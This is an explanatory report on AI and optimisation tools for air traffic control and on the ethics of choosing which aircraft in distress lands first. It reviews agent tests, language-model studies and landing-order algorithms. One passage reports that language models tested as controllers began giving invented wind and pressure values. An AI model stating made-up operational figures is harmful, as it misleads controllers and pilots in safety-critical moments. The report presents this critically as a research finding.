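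Trainees on the five-month Basic course practise on about 30 simulated exercises in Medway, an invented block of en route airspace, and then face unseen test exercises. Carvell and colleagues recreated both sets for the agents and kept the test exercises hidden from them. Each agent controlled three 30-minute test exercises. An instructor watched each run, graded the agent in several areas on a four-point scale and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor considered the three reports together and marked each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

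These grades depend on human judgement, so the researchers checked whether instructors agreed on them. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Agreement was reasonably good, at 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and about as consistent for agents as for trainees.

The researchers tested two agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and studying training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts each aircraft's planned path to search for a safe and efficient set of paths. The researchers tested Falcon once, in January 2025, and Hawk twice, in January and August.

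| Test | Areas marked satisfactory | Areas marked unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Hawk's developers used the instructors' reports to decide what to fix. In January three aircraft had left Medway at the wrong height, one of them so far off that it affected two blocks of airspace above. The assessor also found that Hawk's plans were short-term and did not always take account of the wider traffic. The developers changed Hawk's rules so that it gave more priority to reaching the agreed heights, spotted conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August every aircraft left at the agreed height, and the assessor found that Hawk consistently planned ahead.

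Hawk failed on safety even though it never let two aircraft come closer than the minimum. The assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to "ensure" separation. Ensuring separation is a stricter requirement than maintaining it, because a trainee's instructions must keep aircraft apart even if no more instructions follow.

Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the height of another that is crossing its path. A controller might correctly calculate that the two will miss each other by seven miles and clear the climb. The course instead teaches trainees to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the paths have safely crossed, or to turn one of the aircraft first, so that a slow pilot, a change in the wind or a failed radio cannot bring the two together. Like Hawk, Falcon had no losses of separation but did not ensure safety in several situations.

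An AI adviser would need to meet a similar standard. A landing order may look safe if every aircraft is assumed to land at the first attempt, but windshear prevented that at Prestwick, Edinburgh and Birmingham. A fail-safe order would leave an aircraft short of fuel with somewhere else to land if the one ahead of it blocked the runway. Counting only losses of separation in a simulator would miss this kind of weakness, which is a good reason to have instructors watch the runs.

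The test left out much of what an emergency involves. Medway is en route airspace, so the agents had no runway to share out. They gave instructions through a computer interface, and the researchers did not grade their radio communication. The researchers also fixed the agreements with neighbouring controllers in advance, whereas a controller who changes the landing order during a storm has to renegotiate several of them.

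### Checking a plan before using it

A newer agent, Mallard, uses the same digital twin and deals more directly with the problem that Hawk had. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) designed it to simulate each plan before giving any instructions (*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*). It predicts up to an hour of traffic under different winds and with slow responses from pilots. It also checks what would happen if communications failed for 15 minutes and every aircraft kept following its last instruction. If two aircraft would come too close, Mallard tries a standard remedy, such as moving both on to parallel routes, then simulates all the traffic again to check whether the change has caused a new conflict. The cycle repeats every few seconds.

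Mallard makes this much simulation practical by relying on airspace with fixed, satellite-guided lanes, so it chooses among a limited number of lanes, heights and speeds instead of every possible heading. This is reasonable for orderly en route traffic but less suitable for emergencies, because an aircraft with a failed engine may be unable to hold its height and one short of fuel may need the most direct path. Initial tests have covered only simplified scenarios, in which Mallard resolved the conflicts. British controllers who walked through its decisions found them similar to expert reasoning.

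### Language models as controllers

Hawk, Falcon and Mallard are specialised programs. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, can produce plausible controller speech without any special programming. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, August 2026) tested how often they are right. The researchers transcribed the radio conversation from a Cessna sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay, fed the pilot's messages to nine models, one at a time, and compared the replies with those of the real controllers.

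The conversation has 36 exchanges. The researchers tried five sets of instructions, from a brief description of the role to a long list of rules, and sometimes added a sample conversation from a different flight. As the conversation went on, they gave each model its own previous replies in half the runs and the real controllers' replies in the rest. Another language model, GPT-5.5, then scored 4,500 replies from 1 to 5. These were the replies most similar to the real controllers' words under each set of conditions, so the results show the models at their best.

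The models sounded like controllers, averaging about 4.1 for using callsigns properly and 4.1 for brevity, but they averaged only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. GPT-5.4, the best overall, scored 2.86 for correctness. A human expert rescored 180 replies and gave them an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5. Both rated correctness lowest of all the criteria. The expert could see GPT-5.5's scores while marking, so a fully independent marker might have differed from it more.

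Errors could also build up during a conversation. Under the longest set of instructions, the models increasingly answered "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and each of these replies made another more likely. In one example, a model acknowledged the pilot three times in a row and failed to transfer the flight to the next controller. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it transferred the flight correctly and gave the right radio frequency.

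The low scores for correctness partly reflect missing information, because the models had no radar display, live traffic or current weather. A human controller given only the same transcript would also have to guess many of the answers. A more important problem for an adviser is that, after seeing real controllers report winds and pressure settings, the models began to report invented values. An invented wind or fuel figure could be dangerous in an emergency, especially in a message that otherwise sounds professional.

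All nine models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, which might well do better. But newer models would still need the missing data, and one routine flight is a narrow test of any model. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current language models out of live control and using them to draft routine messages, support training simulators or screen recordings.

### Language models in cockpit emergencies

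*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on emergencies in the cockpit rather than the control room. The 73 tasks are based on the official handbooks of two light aircraft, a single-engine Cessna and a twin-engine Piper. In one task, the model has to restart an engine that has stopped in flight. The model can read the instruments and operate switches while a pilot does the flying. A run counts as a success only if the model completes every required part of the procedure and never breaks a safety rule. Breaking one fails the run, even if the model later corrects the mistake.

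GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of its runs, while the weakest model succeeded in 12.3%. In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the critical result but left something else undone. A low rate of safety violations did not guarantee success. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke a safety rule in only 0.5% of its runs but succeeded in 59.4%.

The researchers ran each task three times to see whether the models were consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded all three times on 53.4% of the tasks. The figure would have been about 38% if its failures had been spread randomly, so they were concentrated in particular tasks. This is encouraging because testing can find such weak spots. But models also left out steps that they had carried out in another run of the same task. An AI adviser that did this might give two controllers different advice about identical traffic.

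The researchers gave the models no checklists or emergency procedures from the handbook, which a real assistant would have, so the scores probably understate what such an assistant could do. But the tasks are simpler than a dispute over a runway, because each involves a single aircraft and has a handbook that defines success. ICAO and the FAA provide no equivalent for two aircraft in distress, so anyone testing an adviser would first have to decide which landing order is correct.

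## How would a program work out who lands first?

A program can pick the best landing order only after somebody has defined "best". Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning and scheduling, have studied the "aircraft landing problem" since the 1970s, and most of their definitions aim to reduce delay. That suits an ordinary busy afternoon, but when some aircraft are short of fuel, a five-minute wait that does no harm to an aircraft with plenty can push another below its final reserve.

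### The standard problem

In the usual version, which Awasthi, Kramer and Lässig (2018), in *Aircraft Landing Problem*, set out, the program starts with three times for each aircraft. The target time is when it would land if it flew straight to the runway at its most economical speed. The earliest time assumes its fastest speed and no holding, and the latest time assumes the longest hold it may fly. The program also needs the gap required between each pair of aircraft, and a penalty for every minute that each one lands early or late. It then chooses landing times (t) that

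minimise Σ (gᵢ × minutes early + hᵢ × minutes late)

while obeying two rules:

Eᵢ ≤ tᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every aircraft i

tⱼ ≥ tᵢ + Sᵢⱼ whenever i lands before j

Σ means "add this up for all the aircraft", g and h are the penalty rates, E and L are the earliest and latest times, and S is the required gap.

The gap between two landing aircraft depends on which goes first. *Extended Aircraft Arrival Management under Uncertainty* (Khassiba, Bastin and colleagues, 2018) lists gaps at Paris Charles de Gaulle of 157 seconds for a medium jet behind a heavy one and 60 seconds for a heavy jet behind a medium one.

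Choosing the order is the difficult part. Five aircraft can land in 120 different orders, ten in 3.6 million and twenty in more than two quintillion. The problem is "NP-hard", which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Once the order is fixed, finding the best landing times is much easier. Awasthi and colleagues' method starts by scheduling every aircraft as late as possible, then moves groups of them earlier as long as this lowers the penalties. Doubling the number of aircraft multiplies the computation by at most eight. The resulting times are the best possible for that order, provided each aircraft has to keep its distance only from the one directly ahead.

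### Five aircraft and one deadline

Suppose five aircraft, A to E, could land at minutes 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, but landings must be at least two minutes apart. E must land by minute 5 to keep its final reserve fuel.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest landing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| First come, first served | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 minutes |
| E moved to third place | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 10 minutes |

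Under first come, first served, aircraft E lands three minutes too late. Moving it to third place lets it land in time, but total delay is ten minutes in either order, so a program that minimises total delay would rank both orders equally.

The tie occurs because the landing times are always 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 if the runway stays busy, whichever aircraft takes each slot. Total delay is the sum of those times minus the sum of the earliest times, so it is the same for all of these orders. Twelve orders keep the runway busy in this way, and E lands in time in only four of them.

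Some other common goals do worse. The longest wait is four minutes under first come, first served, and at least five in any order that keeps E's reserve intact. A program that minimised the longest wait would therefore choose an order that makes E use its reserve. A program that minimised the sum of the squared delays, a common way to avoid putting too much delay on one flight, would do the same.

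The remedy is to require the program to schedule E's landing no later than minute 5. That rules out eight of the twelve orders. The program then uses squared delays to choose among the remaining four, and it picks the one in the table, which keeps the other aircraft in order of arrival.

The deadline itself comes from a simple calculation:

latest landing time = time now + (fuel on board − final reserve) ÷ burn rate

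If E has 200 kg of fuel above its reserve and burns 40 kg a minute, it can wait five minutes before using the reserve. Software written to reduce delays may not handle this limit correctly. *Real-time optimal delay minimization algorithms for aircraft on a same runway* (Lin and Yang, 2026) represents a runway closure by adding its length to every aircraft's latest time. That is reasonable for a timetable, but an aircraft in a hold keeps burning fuel while the runway is closed. With this method, a 20-minute closure would extend E's limit from five minutes to 25, even though E has no extra fuel.

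### How programs search for an order

An exact method finds the best order and proves that no other order beats it. The usual technique is mixed-integer programming, which uses a yes-or-no variable for each pair of aircraft to record which lands first. The solver first allows these variables to be fractions, because that version is easy to solve and sets a limit on how good any real order can be. It then fixes the variables one by one and abandons any branch that cannot improve on the best order found so far.

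Heuristics are faster, but they don't prove that the order they find is the best possible. One of them, tabu search, starts with a single order and repeatedly makes the best available change. It temporarily bans recent changes so that it doesn't keep returning to the same orders. Reinforcement learning does most of its computation in advance. The program trains on thousands of simulated queues, with rewards for low-cost and well-spaced schedules, and can then schedule a new queue almost at once.

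Maru (2025), in *A Graph-Enhanced Deep-Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Aircraft Landing Problem*, compared these approaches on traffic from Paris-Orly airport:

| Method | Average delay cost | Landings in the busiest hour | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | 1,416 | 49 | More than an hour |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,478 | 47 | 1.8 seconds |
| Tabu search | 1,593 | 43 | 41 seconds |
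| First come, first served | 1,770 | 34 | 0.1 seconds or less |

After some 40 hours of training, the learned program came within about 4% of the exact method's cost of 1,416. That figure may not be the true minimum, because Maru had to simplify the exact method to get answers from it, partly by limiting how far aircraft could move in the landing order.

A neural network alone cannot guarantee separation, so Maru added a rule-based step that checks each proposed landing time against the schedule. If the time does not fit, the step tries others, up to seven times. If none of them fits, it goes back to the last schedule that worked. A suitable time may still exist after seven failures, so a program built like this might report that it could not fit E in when a workable order was available.

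The Orly data also contain no fuel figures. Landing windows typically run from 10 minutes before the scheduled time to 15 minutes after. The program's priority score rises with the cost of delay, the shortness of the window and the size of the aircraft, and a light air ambulance would score zero for size.

Exact methods have become faster too. *Scheduling problems of aircraft on a same runway and dual runways* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds the order that finishes soonest for 100 aircraft in under five seconds. Lin and Yang's later version minimises total delay on a pair of runways, one for landings and one for take-offs, and takes under ten seconds. In both cases, the commercial solver CPLEX did not find an optimum within an hour.

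Both methods save computing time by using the pattern in wake gaps. A sequence that runs from the lightest aircraft to the heaviest contains no large gaps, so the program can skip most of the alternatives. The proof of optimality depends on assumptions about those gaps, based on Heathrow's rules, and some of the supporting theorems also assume that aircraft have no latest landing time. A fuel emergency sets a latest landing time, and may also force a light aircraft to land behind a heavy one.

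Computing speed is less of an obstacle in an emergency than these figures suggest. Eight aircraft can land in 40,320 different orders, and an ordinary computer can check them all in about a second. Some schedulers reduce the number by letting each aircraft move only two or three places from its place in the order of arrival. That is fair in a normal queue, but an aircraft in distress at the back of a queue of ten may have to move up nine places.

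### When the aircraft with more fuel landed first

*Sequential Monte Carlo Optimisation for Air Traffic Management* (Eele and Maciejowski, 2015) describes a program, tested in simulation, that plans complete flight paths near an airport. The program had a fuel limit but no instruction about which aircraft should go first. At each update, it generated 10,240 random sets of controls for the aircraft and simulated the next minute of flight in varying wind. It discarded plans that broke a rule and developed new ones from the best of the rest. It then applied the first ten seconds of the best plan and started again.

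Eele and Maciejowski placed two arriving aircraft at the same distance from landing, one with ample fuel and the other with very little, and ran the scenario 20 times. They expected a human controller to give priority to the aircraft short of fuel. Instead, the aircraft with ample fuel landed first in 11 runs.

| Landed first | Runs | Average fuel left on the low-fuel aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with ample fuel | 11 | 22.6 kg |
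| Aircraft with little fuel | 9 | 6.2 kg |

The low-fuel aircraft never ran out, and it had more left when it landed second. Eele and Maciejowski attribute the landing order to that aircraft accelerating sparingly, most likely because the program's objective rewarded saving fuel. They did not test this by removing the reward. The reward applied to both aircraft, so the ban on running out may also have mattered, since it would have ruled out faster plans, which use more fuel, only for the low-fuel aircraft.

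Neither result would be acceptable in practice. At the rate used to plan FR3418's reserve, 22.6 kg of fuel lasts 37 seconds and 6.2 kg lasts 10 seconds. The aircraft would also have needed some of that fuel to touch down, since the simulation counted it as landed once it had lined up close to the runway. The program had to keep the tanks from running empty, which it did in all 20 runs, but it had no rule about final reserve. Eele and Maciejowski concluded that a separate scheduler with its own priorities would have to decide the landing order.

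### Weights for emergencies

Few researchers have studied how to fit an emergency into a queue of other traffic. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) notes that most studies of emergency landings deal with obstacles or the danger to people on the ground, and largely ignore nearby aircraft. It proposes steering an aircraft with degraded performance away from busy corridors, which concerns its path rather than its place in the landing order.

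The closest recent work on landing order concerns drones and air taxis. Mohapatra, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Priority-aware UAS Arrival Planning Framework for Multi-layer UTM*, simulated 12 vehicles descending through two rings of holding points to one landing pad. Their program plans the emergency vehicle before the others still waiting for a plan, and counts each second of its delay five times. It plans the rest one at a time without revisiting earlier choices, which is fast but does not guarantee the best overall schedule.

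Giving the emergency vehicle priority cut its time from arrival to landing from 232 seconds to 142, the minimum for its route. The reported average for all 12 vehicles rose from 189 seconds to 248, but that figure counts the emergency vehicle's time five times. The average is about 200 seconds if each listed time is counted once. The two vehicles it overtook each took about 80 seconds longer, and the three behind them each took about 22 seconds longer.

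The delay was spread less evenly among the other vehicles in a wind of one metre per second. One of the overtaken vehicles took 405 seconds to land, compared with 202 in the same wind without the emergency. If its battery had been low, the delay might have caused a second emergency. The model limits how long any vehicle may take, but it applies the same limit to all of them instead of basing each limit on the vehicle's battery.

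A weight can also let an aircraft miss its deadline. Suppose that moving E up one place saves it two minutes, which count as ten at a weight of five, but puts it behind a heavy jet and delays each of 15 aircraft further back by a minute. Total weighted delay is lower if E stays where it is, even if it then misses its deadline. A weight can also move an aircraft up unnecessarily, because it still applies when the aircraft has half an hour of fuel to spare. Giving every aircraft a deadline avoids both problems, provided that the fuel figures are right.

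### Uncertain fuel and abandoned landings

E's margin in the example is one minute, and small errors can remove it. If E burns 50 kg a minute instead of 40, its deadline moves to minute 4, exactly when it lands. If it has 50 kg less fuel than the program assumes, the deadline falls before minute 4 and no landing order can meet it.

One way to allow for such errors is a chance constraint, which requires a rule to hold with at least a stated probability:

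P(E lands by its deadline) ≥ 0.95

Suppose errors in the estimated deadline follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. E then has about a 98% chance of landing in time at minute 4, so the plan passes. If the standard deviation is one minute, the chance falls to 84% and the plan fails. E would have to land by about 3:21 to reach 95%, but it cannot land before minute 4. Better fuel data could therefore make a plan acceptable without changing the landing order.

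Khassiba and colleagues use constraints of this kind for separation rather than fuel. Their program sets target times, two or three hours ahead, for aircraft to enter the airspace around an airport, and requires each pair to be far enough apart with a chosen probability. It then works out landing times for many possible patterns of early and late arrival. In tests with ten aircraft, its results were 10% better than a "wait-and-see" policy's.

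Requiring each aircraft to have a certain probability of meeting its deadline can make the group seem safer than it is. If five aircraft each have a 95% chance and the errors are independent, the chance that all five meet their deadlines is only 77%. In a storm, the errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same change in wind can affect every aircraft.

Two-stage models like this one also assume that no uncertainty remains when the program makes its second set of decisions, as *A New Simheuristic Approach for Stochastic Runway Scheduling* (2022) points out. In that paper's model, arrival times and the expected time of a change in the weather keep shifting while the program works, and the gaps between aircraft are random too. This is closer to what happened at Prestwick, where FR3418's second windshear warning came at about 50 feet.

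A possible go-around is harder to plan for than an error in the fuel figure. Suppose gusts give every approach a one-in-ten chance of failing, and a second attempt takes ten minutes. If E goes around at minute 4, it lands at minute 14, at least nine minutes into its reserve. Whatever the landing order, E therefore has at most a 90% chance of meeting its deadline at this airport. A program that requires a 95% chance should reject every order and look for another airport.

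The order can still reduce the risk that another aircraft forces E to go around. If B lands at minute 2 and bursts a tyre on the runway, E has nowhere to land. The program could put E directly after A and move B behind it, which would give E a clear approach, much as Birmingham now advises its controllers to provide. The runway would stand empty for four minutes, and total delay would rise from ten minutes to 18. A program that minimised delay would never produce this order unless its designers had put a value on protecting E's approach.

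### Replanning as the situation changes

Even a good runway schedule soon goes out of date. *A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization* (2025) gives the usual planning horizon as 20 to 30 minutes, and notes that wind and unexpected delays can leave near-optimal schedules far from optimal. Arrival managers therefore recalculate regularly, for instance whenever new aircraft data arrive. Mohapatra and colleagues' program recalculates when a new vehicle appears, the wind changes or somebody declares an emergency.

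Khassiba and colleagues point out that frequent replanning makes the sequence unstable and adds to controllers' workload. Arrival managers limit this problem by freezing the order before landing. Ties make the sequence even less stable. In the five-aircraft example, four orders meet E's deadline with the same total delay, so a change of a few seconds in one aircraft's estimated arrival could make the program switch between them for almost no benefit.

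*A mathematical model and heuristic approaches for runway rescheduling* (Hancerliogullari Koksalmis, Rabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that makes stability part of the objective by penalising changes to the planned times and runways as well as late operations. It can either repair the existing schedule locally or build a new one. A sensible advisory version would leave the landing order alone unless an aircraft is likely to miss a fuel deadline.

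Replanning cannot restore options that have already been lost. The jet in the first section could hold for six minutes before it had to divert or give up its alternate. A program that looked only at the landing order might report every minute that the jet was still on course to land in time, until the runway closed and the jet could no longer reach its alternate. The program would also need to treat the last moment for a safe diversion as a deadline, and warn the controller before it passed.

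### When no order meets every deadline

Suppose D must also land by minute 5. If B or C takes the slot at minute 2, D and E cannot both land in time. The solution is to leave the runway empty until minute 3, land D at minute 3 and E at minute 5, and make B and C wait. Total delay rises to 14 minutes. A controller might reasonably think the program had made a mistake, since two aircraft are ready to land and the runway is free. The display should therefore show which deadlines make the gap necessary.

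Now suppose C must land by minute 6 as well. No order meets all three deadlines, and the three best attempts each leave a different aircraft one minute late:

| Order | C (by minute 6) | D (by minute 5) | E (by minute 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, E, B | 2 | 4 | **6** |
| A, C, E, D, B | 2 | **6** | 4 |
| A, D, E, C, B | **7** | 3 | 5 |

In Hancerliogullari Koksalmis and colleagues' model, the program assigns no runway to an aircraft that would miss its deadline. It classifies the aircraft as "unscheduled" and the solution as infeasible. This result is mathematically valid but useless to a controller, because the aircraft still has to land.

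The deadline in this example is also not absolute. An aircraft that lands one minute late has about 29 minutes of fuel left instead of 30, which counts as a fuel emergency but a mild one. An adviser should therefore keep two limits for each aircraft, one for the final reserve and one for the fuel it needs to reach the runway. When there is no alternative, it can let an aircraft use part of its final reserve, keeping the total shortfall as small as possible before it considers ordinary delay.

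When this happens, the program should report that no order meets every deadline and identify the aircraft whose deadlines conflict, here C, D and E. For each of the best orders, it should show how much fuel every aircraft would have on landing and how uncertain that figure is. If it displayed only the first order in the table, the controller might not realise that E would land below its reserve or that there were two other choices.

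The program could also calculate what would remove the conflict. If C could safely divert, D and E would both land in time. Gaps of 90 seconds instead of two minutes would let C land at minute 2, D at minute 3.5 and E at minute 5, though only the controller could judge whether such gaps were safe. If neither is possible, all three orders have the same total shortfall, and someone has to decide which aircraft will land below its reserve.

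## Which emergency should come first?

The program's designers decide in advance which emergency should come first, when they choose what the program will minimise. If it adds up each aircraft's fuel shortfall in minutes, a missing minute counts the same on a jet with 50 people as on one with 180. If it multiplies each shortfall by the number of people on board, the fuller aircraft usually goes first. Choosing between these methods requires a judgement about what a landing order is for, which better mathematics cannot settle.

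A controller might have to choose between two aircraft in distress once in a career, while a program would make that choice the same way at every airport that installed it. Aviation has almost no literature on how to rank two such aircraft. Most of the useful arguments come from medicine, where doctors have long had to share out organs, ventilators and their own time.

### First to declare, or least time left

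The simplest rule is to land aircraft in the order in which they declared an emergency. It extends the first come, first served principle that controllers already use, and it needs no estimates. It also doesn't require anyone to weigh one planeload of people against another, and anyone can check afterwards from the radio recordings whether it was followed.

In hospitals, however, first come, first served favours patients who are well informed and well connected, as Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel argued in *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009). In air traffic control, it would favour crews who report problems early. *Out of Options, Out of Time* (Shieff, 2021) describes a charter flight that ran out of fuel in a holding pattern in 2016 while another aircraft landed. The crew knew that their fuel was critically low but seemed unwilling to tell controllers. The flight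 was carrying the Brazilian football club Chapecoense to Medellín, and 71 people died. The other aircraft, an Airbus with a suspected fuel leak, had reported its problem first, so first come, first served would also have let it land first.

Ranking aircraft by least time left bases the order on the danger instead of on what the crew said. It is also easy to compute when fuel is the only problem. But a fire or a passenger's heart attack has no known time limit, so someone would have to invent one. If an aircraft is five minutes away with three minutes of fuel, the rule would also keep the runway clear for it, which may endanger another that could have landed. Medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, has a category for people who are unlikely to survive whatever anyone does, but fuel estimates are rarely good enough to justify putting an aircraft in it.

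Giving priority to the aircraft with the least time left also rewards airlines for carrying less fuel. If a carrier paid to load an extra 15 minutes of fuel, its flight would wait behind a competitor's that had loaded the minimum. But passengers do not choose the fuel load, so a regulator should later penalise the airline that loaded less, rather than make its passengers wait.

### Counting aircraft or counting people

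A program could instead forecast the harm from each landing order and choose the order that would result in the fewest aircraft lost, or the fewest deaths, on average if the same situation were repeated many times.

Suppose aircraft X carries 180 people and has a 2% chance of being lost if it lands first and 3% if it lands second. Aircraft Y carries 50 people, and its chances are 1% and 3%. Assume for now that nobody survives a loss.

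| | X lands first | Y lands first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths on X | 180 × 2% = 3.6 | 180 × 3% = 5.4 |
| Expected deaths on Y | 50 × 3% = 1.5 | 50 × 1% = 0.5 |
| Total expected deaths | **5.1** | 5.9 |
| Expected aircraft lost | 0.05 | **0.04** |

Minimising deaths puts X first, while minimising aircraft lost puts Y first. The difference comes from the risk that waiting adds. Making X wait adds one percentage point of risk for each of 180 people, or 1.8 expected deaths. Making Y wait adds two points for each of 50 people, or 1.0 expected deaths. Waiting therefore adds more expected deaths on X but more risk for each person on Y.

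The best argument for minimising deaths is that it gives every life the same weight. Someone who knew they would be on one of the two aircraft, but not in which seat, should want X to land first, because their average risk would be 2.2% instead of 2.6%. Triage after a disaster also usually aims to save as many people as possible. However, this approach would repeatedly put people on smaller aircraft at greater risk, because a regional turboprop would almost always wait behind a wide-body jet with a similar problem. Once a program counts passengers, someone may also ask why it does not give extra weight to children, a question that medical ethicists have argued over for decades and aviation has avoided.

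Minimising aircraft lost means that a passenger's place in the queue does not depend on how many other people are on board. The philosopher John Taurek went further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), arguing that numbers alone give no reason to save five strangers instead of one. Most philosophers reject that conclusion, but a milder version of the argument compares people one at a time, and it supports Y because everyone on Y stands to lose more by waiting than anyone on X. However, this rule treats a freighter with two pilots like an Airbus A380 with 500 people on board. The freighter would land first even if waiting were only slightly more dangerous for it than for the A380, which few people would accept.

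### Could anyone know the risks?

Small errors in these figures can reverse the answer. If Y's risk when it lands second is really 5%, putting X first gives 6.1 expected deaths and putting Y first still gives 5.9, so both rules now favour Y. The answer changes when Y's risk passes 4.6%. An even smaller error in X's risk has the same effect. If X's risk when it lands second is 2.5% instead of 3%, putting Y first gives 5.0 expected deaths and putting X first gives 5.1.

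The answer also depends on the assumption that nobody survives a crash. More than half of the people on Avianca 52 survived. With the original risks, if half the people on X would survive a crash but nobody on Y would, putting Y first gives fewer deaths.

Nobody could know an aircraft's risk of crashing to within a percentage point or two. Researchers would need records of roughly 1,000 comparable flights, of which 30 or 50 had crashed, to tell a 3% risk from a 5% risk by counting, and no such records exist. A simulator could produce a precise figure, but that figure would depend on assumptions about the wind, the crew and the damage to the aircraft. Live data would also leave wide uncertainty. If two of the last ten approaches to a runway had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 56%.

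Controllers may lack even the basic facts about an emergency. SKYbrary reports that one European air traffic service had trouble finding out the full circumstances of emergency aircraft that other units had handed over to it.

Ambulance crews at a major accident sort patients into a few categories using simple checks such as breathing and pulse, often in under a minute each, rather than calculating each patient's chance of survival. An advisory program could likewise sort aircraft into those that cannot wait, those that can wait for one landing, and those that can wait longer. Large differences would still determine the order. X and Y would probably fall into the same category, and the program should then report a tie instead of presenting 5.1 as better than 5.9.

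In a tie, the controller would look for somewhere else to land one of the aircraft, such as a second runway or a nearby military airfield. If there is nowhere, a tie-break has to settle the order. The number of people on board is a reasonable tie-break, because it would matter only when the risks were too close to tell apart. Order of declaration would be less contentious but easier to exploit.

### People who are not on board

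In October 1992 an El Al Boeing 747 freighter lost two engines after leaving Amsterdam and crashed into blocks of flats while trying to return. The crash killed 43 people, 39 of them on the ground. Landing order played no part, but a program that considered only the people on board would have counted four lives at risk.

Counting people on the ground can change whether X or Y should come first. If a crash of Y would kill more than 40 people on the ground on average, and a crash of X would kill none, giving Y priority minimises deaths. People on the ground arguably have a stronger claim than passengers, since they did not choose to fly. A German government commission on automated driving took a similar view in 2017. It accepted that manufacturers might program cars to reduce injuries overall, but said those who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice people not involved in creating them.

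Deaths on the ground would be even harder to estimate accurately than the risk of a crash, because they depend on exactly where the aircraft comes down. Controllers can often do more to protect people on the ground by choosing where a damaged aircraft flies than by changing its place in the queue. For example, they can keep it over water while it waits.

### The controller's discretion

Controllers currently decide which emergency comes first, because ICAO and the FAA consider emergencies too varied for exact rules. A controller can hear that a pilot is struggling, or remember that the last crew to land reported water on the runway. The program's data may not include either fact. When a controller decides, there is also an identifiable person to explain the decision afterwards.

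The weakness of leaving the choice to controllers is that two good ones might choose differently, and neither might be able to explain why. They also have to choose while handling their other work. At Birmingham in 2023, a busy controller left another aircraft ahead of a Boeing 787 that had declared a fuel emergency, though any sensible rule would have put the 787 first.

Software could leave the decision to the controller by showing what each landing order would mean for every aircraft without recommending one. This would work for two or three aircraft if the controller had a minute to compare the options. The designers would still have some influence, because the screen has to list one order first.

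### How a rule changes what pilots report

On 13 August 2011, two crews said they needed the same runway in Shanghai because they were short of fuel. A Qatar Airways Boeing 777, diverted from Pudong airport by bad weather, declared a Mayday on its way to Hongqiao. The captain of a Juneyao Airlines Airbus A320, also approaching Hongqiao, refused six instructions to give way. VOA News' *Chinese Airline Sanctioned Over Emergency Incident* (2011) reports that controllers had to rearrange other traffic so that the Qatar jet could land.

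Both crews had exaggerated how short of fuel they were. The table combines the early reports in Shanghai Daily's *Qatar, Juneyao both 'lied' about remaining fuel* with the Chinese regulator's later findings, reported in Inquirer News' *China low-fuel landing row reflects growing pains* (2011).

| | Crew's claim | Early reports | Regulator's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar Airways 777 | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 18 minutes |
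| Juneyao A320 | 4 minutes | 60 minutes | 42 minutes |

A program that ranked aircraft by the crews' claims would have put the Juneyao flight first, although it had more than twice as much flying time left as the Qatar flight. The Qatar crew gained little by exaggerating, because the true figure of 18 minutes would have justified a Mayday. The regulator permanently barred the Juneyao captain from flying in China and cut the airline's flights by 10%, but left Qatar's authority to deal with the Qatar crew's conduct.

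Exaggeration can also become routine. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2008) found that declarations of minimum or emergency fuel on flights into Newark rose from 44 in 2005 to 151 in 2007. Pilots on one service from Barcelona declared minimum fuel 23 times in a year. An FAA inspector worried that Continental Airlines was using declarations as a "flight planning tool" to reach Newark without diverting. "Minimum fuel" carries no right to priority, but controllers told the investigators they would give priority if a pilot's message was unclear.

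The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that pilots were making unnecessary minimum fuel calls to land sooner. A sample of 20 Continental flights landed with an average of 64 minutes of fuel, and none had less than the required 45. Some may have had that much left only because controllers had helped them land sooner. Strong headwinds and the use of smaller jets across the Atlantic also contributed to the rise in calls. Part of the rise reflects better record-keeping, since Newark's tower manager had told supervisors to make sure they logged the calls.

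Other crews say too little. An airline pilot writes in AVweb's *One Step Short of Declaring* that a crew who declare an emergency because of their own mistake could end up on television or out of work, so most professionals prefer a middle course if they can find one. FLYING's *Can There Be Consequences for Declaring an Emergency in Flight?* calls the fear of official punishment a misconception. AVweb's *Declaring an Emergency* also finds severe FAA penalties rare, though its evidence concerns non-commercial incidents. The pilot's concern can still be valid, because an employer or a newspaper may be harsher than the regulator.

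A fuel Mayday can still lead to a formal investigation. In July 2018, a China Airlines 737 made three failed approaches to Toyama and declared an emergency on its way to another airport. The Japan Transport Safety Board (2020) investigated the event as a serious incident. Crews who expect an investigation may wait a few more minutes before declaring. At Newark, by contrast, the local FAA office investigated only three of 16 fuel emergencies in 2007, which gave airlines little reason to worry about declaring too often.

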